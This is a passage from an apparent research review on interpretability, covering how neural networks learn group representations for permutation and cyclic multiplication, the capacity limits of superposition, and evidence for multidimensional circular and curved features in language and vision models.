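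The counts for the cyclic groups may overstate how many irreps the networks store. One C₁₁₈ network learned the frequencies 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, followed by 2, 20, 24, 28, 44 and 56. The last six are the doubles of the first six if f and 118 − f are treated as the same frequency, since they describe the same plane. The network may therefore have stored six planes, with the ReLU producing the other six as overtones. Several other cyclic runs show the same pattern less completely.

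### Irreps or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same architecture on S₅ and S₆ and described a different algorithm. In their account, the networks test whether the product belongs to certain subsets of the group instead of multiplying matrices.

Suppose the network has to determine whether xy moves object j to position i. The permutation y acts first and moves j to y(j), so xy moves j to i only if x moves y(j) to i, which means y(j) = x⁻¹(i). A neuron can check this by assigning a different number to each of the five objects, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Its input from x is the number for x⁻¹(i), and its input from y is minus the number for y(j). The two inputs cancel exactly when xy moves j to i.

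A ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a partner neuron with the opposite signs must detect that case. If either neuron fires, the product does not move j to i. Together, the 25 pairs (i, j) identify every permutation.

The permutations with the same value of y(j) form a coset of the subgroup of permutations that leave j in place. A coset is the set you get by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron had nearly constant input on each coset of some subgroup. This was not always a subgroup that leaves some j in place. For one neuron, the subgroup had 20 elements and six cosets.

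The coset and irrep accounts are closely related. A function that is constant on the cosets of the permutations fixing j takes one value on each of the five cosets, and once we subtract its mean, it belongs to the standard irrep. Likewise, functions that are constant on the six cosets of the 20-element subgroup and average to zero belong to one of the five-dimensional irreps. The coset description is more specific, since each choice of j gives only a 4-dimensional family within the 16-dimensional space of functions belonging to the standard irrep.

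*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* combines the two descriptions. In its account, a circuit consists of an irrep ρ, a fixed vector a, and a finite set of vectors that the group permutes. For every pair of vectors p and q in the set, one neuron computes

ReLU(pᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)q)

and contributes to the score of z with weight −pᵀρ(z)q. For the standard irrep of S₅, the set contains the five coordinate axes, each with its mean subtracted. If a is the list (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), then pᵀρ(x)a is the number for x⁻¹(i) and aᵀρ(y)q is the number for y(j). This is exactly the neuron in the coset example.

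Adding up all 25 neurons gives each candidate z the score

−Σ pᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)q · ReLU(aᵀ(p − q))

For the correct z, the matrix in the middle is the identity. The inner product of p and q is then largest when p = q, where the ReLU is zero, so the correct answer avoids the largest penalties. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the correct answer scores 8 and every other candidate scores at most 6.

These scores also differ from traces, which fall by the same amount for every swap. In this circuit, swapping the objects numbered 4 and 2 lowers the score by 2, while swapping those numbered 4 and −4 lowers it by 8. Chughtai and colleagues found that traces explained 84.8% of the variance of the scores in their S₅ network, and they attribute the rest to ReLUs multiplying imperfectly. The unified circuit suggests, more specifically, that part of the rest could come from such differences between swaps.

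The embeddings in one such circuit need only the orbit ρ(x)a, which spans k dimensions, while the output weights pᵀρ(z)q involve the whole matrix. An embedding of rank 16 for the four-dimensional standard irrep therefore requires at least four circuits with different vectors a. The S₅ network used 119 neurons for this irrep, enough for four circuits of 25 neurons each.

A program based on the unified account can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without trying every input. For S₅, the program runs three times faster than checking every input and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. The earlier accounts alone gave no useful bound. For the other 55% of the networks, either the unified account is incomplete or the bound is too loose to confirm it.

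### Why each neuron uses a single irrep

In all three accounts, a neuron works with one irrep. In the S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues, 7 neurons handled the sign irrep, 119 handled the standard irrep, and 2 were always off.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) gave an early explanation based on the best possible network rather than the training process. It considers networks with one hidden layer that, for a given size of the weights, separate the correct answer from the wrong ones by the largest margin. For groups whose irreps are all real, it proves that every neuron in such a network uses a single irrep and that all the irreps are present, with more neurons for those of higher dimension. Most of the networks in the table left out some irreps, so training with a limited number of ReLU neurons evidently does not reach this optimum.

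He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that gradient training from a random start almost surely drives each neuron to a single nontrivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). In general, a function from a k-dimensional irrep ρ is a weighted sum of the k² entries of ρ(x), whose weights form a k × k matrix. After training, this matrix has rank one, so the function is pᵀρ(x)a for two vectors p and a. The vectors in a neuron's two input functions and its output function also align with one another, much as p, q and a do in the unified circuit. The theorem does not require p and q to come from a finite set.

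The proof tracks a measure of how well a neuron's input and output weights match, which increases during training. Points where training could stop with several irreps, or with a matrix of higher rank, are unstable in at least one direction, so training from a random initialization almost never ends there.

The assumptions are fairly strong:

- The activation function squares its input instead of applying a ReLU.
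- The network trains on the whole multiplication table, so the theorem does not address generalization to unseen pairs.
- The input and output weight vectors of each neuron keep a fixed length, and a later stage of training adjusts only how strongly each neuron counts.
- The loss is an approximation that is accurate while the network's scores are close to zero. The authors bound the difference from true training only over a finite time, whereas the theorem describes the limit of infinite time.

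He and colleagues also prove that the resulting network is accurate for abelian groups in which every nontrivial irrep differs from its complex conjugate. For other groups, they assume the network is accurate and support this assumption with experiments, including one on a non-abelian group with 21 elements.

With the approximate loss, the neurons do not interact, so each one settles on an irrep according to its own starting weights. For the same class of abelian groups, He and colleagues prove that all the nontrivial irreps are equally likely.

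This can't be the whole explanation for the networks of Chughtai and colleagues. If each of 128 neurons were assigned independently and at random to one of the 56 planes of C₁₁₃, about 50 planes would have at least one neuron. The trained networks kept 10 to 15, some of which may be overtones. Something in ordinary training, perhaps weight decay or interaction between neurons, concentrates the neurons on far fewer irreps.

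### Selection or superposition

In the toy model of superposition, features share dimensions because they are rarely active together. Irreps in the multiplication task are always active, since ρ(x) is an invertible matrix for every x. The toy model therefore predicts that a narrow network will keep some irreps and drop the rest.

The measurements agree with this prediction. If two irreps use separate sets of neurons, their subspaces in the hidden layer are perpendicular, with a worst-case overlap of zero. Separate neurons also prevent the ReLU from mixing the irreps, which perpendicular subspaces alone would not do. The hidden layer always had enough dimensions for the learned irreps. Among the fully connected networks, the one that needed the most dimensions was an S₆ network that learned the sign and four five-dimensional irreps. Their full matrices need 1 + 4 × 25 = 101 dimensions, and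 the hidden layer has 128.

The representations of the inputs and their product overlap somewhat within each irrep. After the ReLU, the neurons for the standard irrep still contain more of ρ(x) and ρ(y) than of ρ(xy), which accounts for only 11% of their variance. Chughtai and colleagues explain that the directions for ρ(xy) are not perpendicular to those for ρ(x) and ρ(y), so the output layer also picks up some of them. The inputs to a computation therefore interfere with its result, and this happens on every input.

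But the networks stored only some irreps even when they had enough dimensions for all of them. Each embedding for S₅ had 256 dimensions, more than twice the 120 needed for all the irreps, but the network used only 17 dimensions. A single faithful irrep is enough to solve the task, so storing the others brings little benefit. In the 2022 toy model, by contrast, the loss penalizes every feature that the network leaves out.

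Varying the width gives only slightly stronger evidence. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S₅ experiment with between 32 and 256 hidden neurons. The smaller networks often failed to generalize. Those that succeeded used the same algorithm, and the width had no noticeable effect on which irreps they learned. Some small networks learned the sign irrep early and replaced it late in training with one of higher dimension. This is consistent with selection under a shortage of neurons, although the researchers did not measure overlaps between irreps at different widths.

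A better test would make the irreps sparse by training one network to multiply in many groups, with each input coming from only one of them. Irreps of different groups would then never be active together, and the toy model would predict that they overlap once the layer is too narrow for all of them. If each group acted on its own irreps and left the others unchanged, this overlap would rule out exact linear symmetry.

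### Why the choice varies between seeds

Networks with the same architecture and training data learn different irreps when their random starting weights differ. Over 50 seeds on S₅, fully connected networks most often learned two irreps, typically the sign and the standard one. They learned the other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones less often, at about equal rates, and never learned the six-dimensional one. The number of irreps learned also varied, and nobody has explained why networks learn some irreps rather than others.

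An irrep's dimension does not predict well whether networks will learn it. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to use irreps of at most four dimensions, but several runs learned five-dimensional ones. Networks also prefer the standard irrep to the other four-dimensional one, which multiplies the standard matrices by the sign. The sign-multiplied irrep would perform better for the same size of weights, because its trace is 4 for the right answer and at most 1 for a wrong one, while the standard irrep's trace can reach 2 for a wrong answer.

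In He and colleagues' experiments, neurons learned high-dimensional irreps more often. An irrep of dimension k has k² coefficients, so it tends to start with a larger share of the random weights, and training amplifies that lead. On S₅, by contrast, the largest irrep never appeared.

Counting neurons may explain part of the difference. In the unified account, a circuit has one neuron for every pair of vectors in a set that the group permutes, and the character table of S₅ determines the smallest possible set for each irrep:

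| Irrep of S₅ | Dimension | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons in one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| One five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| The other five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

A layer of 128 neurons has room for several standard circuits but not for a single six-dimensional one, which matches the two ends of the ranking. The explanation fails in the middle of the ranking, where it wrongly predicts that one five-dimensional irrep should be much more common than the other. The transformers did not learn the six-dimensional irrep either, even with 512 neurons, though there were only four runs on S₅.

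### Storing features and computing with them

The group networks need much more space to compute with an irrep than to store it. Four dimensions are enough to represent a permutation of five objects, but a complete circuit for multiplying two permutations takes 25 neurons.

A similar gap exists for features in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit proved this in 2024 for certain families of sparse tasks with yes-or-no outputs. A fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs to be wider than a layer that only stores the outputs.

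A simple counting argument, which is not their proof, shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a network has to compute T outputs, each the logical AND of two of T inputs, and we fix in advance how the layers encode inputs and outputs. Each output has about T²/2 possible pairs, so specifying the pairs for all the outputs takes about 2T log₂T − T bits. The weights have to contain this information, and a layer of width d has d² weights, so d must grow at least as fast as √(T log T). By contrast, storing sparse outputs needs a width that grows only with the logarithm of T.

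For a million outputs and one layer with 16 bits per weight, the count requires a width of about 1,560. If ten outputs are active at a time, the compressed sensing formula s log(T/s), without its constant factor, gives a width of 115 for storage.

The argument extends to features with several dimensions. Constructions known as circuits in superposition pack whole small networks into a wider one and give each small network its own subspace. If T small networks have width k, each of their layers has k² weights, and a layer of the wide network has d². At equal precision, the wide network can therefore hold roughly

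T ≤ (d/k)²

small networks with arbitrary weights. Perpendicular subspaces allow d/k of them, so superposition can at most square the number. At width 4,096 and k = 8, this raises the limit from 512 to about 262,000. That is still far below the 5 × 10³⁸ subspaces that such a layer can store with a worst-case overlap of 0.3, so computation is by far the tighter limit.

Interference reduces the number further. Let Vₜ be the basis of small network t's subspace and Aₜ the matrix that it applies in one layer. The wide network can run all the small ones at once with the weight matrix

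W = Σₜ VₜAₜVₜᵀ

Suppose that s small networks are active with activations of length 1, that the subspaces have random orientations, and that the matrices Aₜ preserve lengths and are unrelated to one another. Each idle network picks up a false reading with an average squared length of sk/d. It then applies its own matrix and writes the result back into the layer. With T networks, this noise has a total squared length of about Tsk/d, and the readout of any one network catches a fraction k/d of it. The squared error is therefore about

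Tsk²/d²

With ten active networks and a squared error of at most 0.1, a layer of width 4,096 can run about 2,600 networks of width 8, roughly five times as many as with perpendicular subspaces. This estimate covers a single linear step. In a deeper network, errors from one layer enter the next, so the layers need a nonlinear step, such as a threshold on each block's length, to suppress errors in the idle networks before they build up.

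## Evidence for packed subspaces in trained language and vision models

So far, the evidence that large trained models have multidimensional features is much better than the evidence that the subspaces of these features overlap. Researchers knew in advance which features to look for in the small networks of the previous sections, but in a large model they have to find the features first, and their search methods limit what they can find.

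### Circles that language models use

Engels and colleagues searched two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, by clustering the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from their activations. They expected each circle to produce a cluster, because an autoencoder with enough directions covers a circle with many similar ones. For each cluster, they reconstructed activations using only its directions and plotted the reconstructions along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most.

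Engels et al. sorted about 25,000 directions in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters, inspected about half the clusters by eye, and found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and found weekdays and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. They also ranked the GPT-2 clusters by a score combining the separability and mixture indices. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, though a different way of combining the indices put months at 105th. They could not tell whether some of the other high-scoring clusters were features they had failed to interpret.

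Some inputs also fall between the named points on the circles. In Mistral, "winter" lies between December and January, and "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "Monday" does. This partly answers the objection that seven separate points are a mixture under the literal definition.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months correctly. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the word "Monday" to a circle, moved the point on the circle to a different day, and measured how the model's scores for the possible answers changed. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. Experiments that also moved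 the point off the circle indicated that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

Intervening in the plane that clustering had found in Mistral's layer 8 also put the new answer ahead of the old one, by an average of 2.01 points, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted specifically to these prompts. When the researchers applied both planes two layers earlier, the one from clustering gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect.

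GPT-2 has the circles in its activations, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as guessing would. The presence of a circle therefore does not guarantee that the model can do arithmetic with it.

These interventions do not test whether a model can read the circle despite interference from other features. When Engels and colleagues moved the point on the circle, they also set the rest of the activation vector at that word to its average over all the prompts. This stops any backup copies of the day from influencing the answer, but it also fixes every other feature at that word.

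*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) leaves the other features in place. The experiment uses the names and release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. A probe finds functions of the date that can be predicted linearly from the activations of Llama 2-7b, and then finds the direction in which the layer represents each function. These directions trace a curve in the layer's activation space. Adding vectors along this curve to the activations steered the model's completions of prompts about release dates towards a chosen year. The later layers therefore read the year while other features were active, although a large enough added vector would outweigh any interference.

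Bhalla and colleagues found more such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sets of prompts that differ mainly in one quantity, such as an age or a temperature, and plotted the activations. The activations for colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it. Moving the activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. Because the prompts hold most other content constant, the method isolates one feature at a time and does not show how that feature shares the layer with others.

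### How many dimensions a feature takes

The weekday circle usually appears in the second and third principal components, while the first measures how strongly the feature is present and sets the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole structure is best described as a cone, which needs three dimensions rather than two.

The most systematic measurement comes from Fel and colleagues, who report that concepts in DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels, typically have two to four dimensions. They trained their block-sparse featurizers on the final layer, which has width 768, and allowed each block up to 16 dimensions. For each block, they calculated the covariance matrix of its coordinates over the inputs on which it was active. If the eigenvalues of this matrix are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the stable rank is

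(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / λ₁²

This measure is 1 if the block varies along a single direction and equals the block's dimension if it varies equally in all directions. Its average over blocks levelled off near three, even when each block had 16 dimensions.

Stable rank mostly reflects how much the largest direction dominates, so it can be far below the number of dimensions a block uses. Fel and colleagues also report the effective rank, which gives small directions more weight. For 16-dimensional blocks, the effective rank was about 10 with two of the featurizers and about 3 with the group lasso version, whose penalty concentrates each block on a few directions. The estimate of "two to four" is an average for one layer of one model, and it depends on the choice of measure.

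One block in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, shows how far the measures can diverge. Fel and colleagues found that this single 16-dimensional block responds to curves at every orientation, whereas previous work had found neurons in the network that respond to curves at particular orientations. As a synthetic curve turns through 360°, the block's contribution follows a closed path, which they split into harmonics. The first harmonic goes around its plane once per turn, the second twice, and so on. The first four account for 59%, 18%, 12% and 7% of the variance. To check that the higher harmonics were real, they fed the block a pure first harmonic plus noise, which put only 0.04% of the variance into each of the others.

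Orientation is a single number, but four harmonics take up eight dimensions. If each harmonic traces a round loop, the stable rank of this path is about 2.3, or 3.4 if computed from the coordinates instead of their covariance matrix. The effective rank is between six and seven. The participation ratio, (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), is about 5 and may be the most relevant measure for questions of capacity. It has the same form as the fractional dimensionality Dᵢ of a multidimensional feature that overlaps with no other.

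Fel and colleagues also compare block sizes by the length of the description each gives of an activation vector. The description includes the active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks shorten the description mainly by making it easier to specify what is active because, as in compressed sensing, there are far fewer possible sets of blocks than sets of separate directions. Larger blocks leave less error but have more coordinates to list. At an error of 20%, which barely affects classification in DINOv3, the Grassmannian featurizer gives the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. For the vanilla featurizer the best size is one to three, so single directions are sometimes best. Fel and colleagues caution that these minima are shallow and that only the general advantage of moderate blocks is reliable.

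Some features in language models seem to have many more dimensions. In a second experiment, Modell analysed the names of 17,381 places in the United States and used 32 functions of location. After a suitable rotation, many of these functions picked out individual states. A linear readout could not do this from latitude and longitude alone, because it can only divide a flat map along a straight line. Extra dimensions let the next layer make more distinctions, which works against any pressure to store features compactly. But they also take up room. Llama 2-7b has width 4,096, enough for only 128 perpendicular subspaces of dimension 32.

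### Whether the subspaces overlap

The multidimensional features found so far are too few to have to overlap with one another. The three cones in GPT-2 together need nine of 768 dimensions. Overlap with one-dimensional features is more likely, since the autoencoder learned about 25,000 directions in the same layer, but Engels and colleagues did not measure it.

Clustering by similarity cannot show how much features overlap, because it puts similar directions into the same cluster. Different clusters therefore tend to be nearly perpendicular, and two strongly overlapping features would probably end up in one cluster. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. Two directions with a higher similarity can still end up in different clusters if neither is among the other's two nearest neighbours, so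 the method does not strictly limit overlap. Their test with planted circles did not cover overlap either, because it used two perpendicular planes, only one of which was active at a time.

Cosine similarity can also fail to group directions that belong together. The directions that span a feature may be perpendicular to one another, and directions that cover distant parts of a curve may have low similarity. Bhalla and colleagues took nine autoencoder directions from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity did not separate the three groups, but statistics on which directions fire together did. This weakness of cosine similarity may be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few multidimensional features, although nine directions are a small test.

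Grouping by co-activation assumes nothing about angles, so one could still measure overlap afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues used their Ising model to group the directions of an entire autoencoder this way. They recovered temperatures, colours and political bias, along with a feature they had not been looking for, the uncertainty of a scientific measurement. The groups are less compact than the theory of packed subspaces would suggest. They trained five types of autoencoder on this layer, and on average these needed many more directions to reconstruct a feature than the feature has dimensions.

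*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* goes further than clustering by requiring the subspaces to be exactly perpendicular. Its method rotates the layer's activations and divides the new coordinates into blocks, choosing the rotation so that every activation has a close neighbour within each block. This should happen when a block contains one group of mutually exclusive features, because the activations then lie along a few lines instead of filling the subspace.

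The paper tests the result in GPT-2 small on variables from circuits that other researchers worked out, such as which token came before the current one. For each variable, it replaces one block at a time with its value from another input and records how unevenly the effects are spread across blocks. The score is 0 if all blocks matter equally and approaches 1 if a single block accounts for the entire effect. Averaged over five tests, the method scored 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best alternative. In models with two billion parameters, the paper also reports separate subspaces for knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from training.

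These results are some evidence that certain variables lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The method starts with small blocks and merges any two that share too much information, so heavy overlap everywhere would have left only a few large blocks. But the block dimensions always add up to the layer's width, which rules out superposition between blocks by construction. A score of 0.71 could reflect real overlap between variables or an imperfect search, and the experiment cannot show which.

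The featurizers of Fel and colleagues have the opposite limitation, because their dictionaries are so large that blocks must overlap. The largest dictionary of three-dimensional blocks has 32,768 blocks, whose dimensions add up to 128 times the layer's width. By the packing results, the average overlap over all pairs is at least 0.0039, almost exactly the value for random subspaces. This minimum follows from the number of blocks, which the researchers chose, so it would hold even if the network itself had no superposition. Fel and colleagues assume that features active together have nearly perpendicular subspaces, because less interference would help the network.

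Modell's probe assumes that the activation vector is the sum of one part that depends on the date and another that depends on everything else, and that the two parts vary independently. Real data can violate the independence assumption. Disco songs, for example, date mostly from the 1970s, so the probe could wrongly include a disco direction in the date feature.

The probe's accuracy does not cleanly measure overlap either. If the two parts of the sum occupied subspaces that shared no direction, a linear readout could isolate the date and predict each function perfectly. The actual predictions are imperfect, but this could be due to overlap or to the model not knowing when many of these works came out.

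None of these studies reports principal angles between different features among its main results. *Arithmetic in the Wild* comes closest, but it compares subspaces for the same variable across tasks, so its measurement concerns shared representations rather than packing. The Grassmannian featurizer would make a direct test easy because it already stores an orthonormal basis for each block. Researchers would first have to exclude pairs of blocks that cover parts of the same feature, since these would overlap for reasons unrelated to superposition. They could then compare the remaining pairs with random subspaces and check whether features that are often active together overlap less than others.

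### Structure that superposition does not explain

Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the relative positions of feature directions contain information that superposition does not explain. The weekday circle is one of his examples. The superposition hypothesis explains how a layer can represent many features by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, but not why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

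To illustrate the objection, suppose the seven days are shuffled around the circle. The directions would have the same inner products, but between different pairs of days, so the worst-case overlap would not change. If at most one day is active at a time and all are equally common, the average interference would also stay the same. But "two days later" is a fixed rotation only if the days are in calendar order or a regular variation of it, such as stepping two places for each day. A network that does arithmetic with weekdays could therefore benefit more from some arrangements than others, even though packing bounds don't distinguish between them.

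Treating the circle as one multidimensional feature explains only part of this. The multidimensional hypothesis allows the days to form a heptagon in a plane, but it does not explain their order, because shuffling them would leave the feature just as irreducible by either statistical index. The order can come from the task, as with rotations, or from the training data. Neighbouring months tend to occur in similar texts, which was enough to produce a circle in the bag-of-words models. Bhalla and colleagues likewise build on earlier findings that the shapes in language models reflect symmetries in the statistics of language.

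Mendel's argument also applies to relations between features. If a network places related features close together because this helps its computations, their subspaces will overlap more than random subspaces even when the layer has room to separate them, so high overlap would not show that the layer is short of space.

### Irreps outside group tasks

The best-documented features all have abelian symmetries, namely cyclic groups for weekdays and months and the rotations of a circle for curve orientation. The InceptionV1 block resembles the curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) from the discussion of symmetry, which is a single feature in the statistical sense but consists of several irreps. If rotating the image transformed the layer's activations by a length-preserving linear map, Schur's lemma would require the planes of the different harmonics to be perpendicular. Fel and colleagues do not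 report the angles between these planes.

None of these studies identifies an irrep of a non-abelian group. Fel and colleagues come closest to a setting where one might occur. They rendered twelve objects under a sun that moved in both azimuth and elevation, and searched DINOv3 for blocks that followed the lighting. The sun's direction is a point on a sphere, and three-dimensional rotations act on such directions through a three-dimensional irrep. But the two blocks that stood out tracked the object's brightness and the amount of shadow, neither of which has a direction.

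Language models might need such irreps to follow a story in which three people keep swapping three objects, because the order of the swaps matters. A search like that of Engels and colleagues could miss the resulting feature. If a network stored the holder of one object as a corner of a triangle in the S₃ plane, the triangle's high mixture index would lower the feature's rank.
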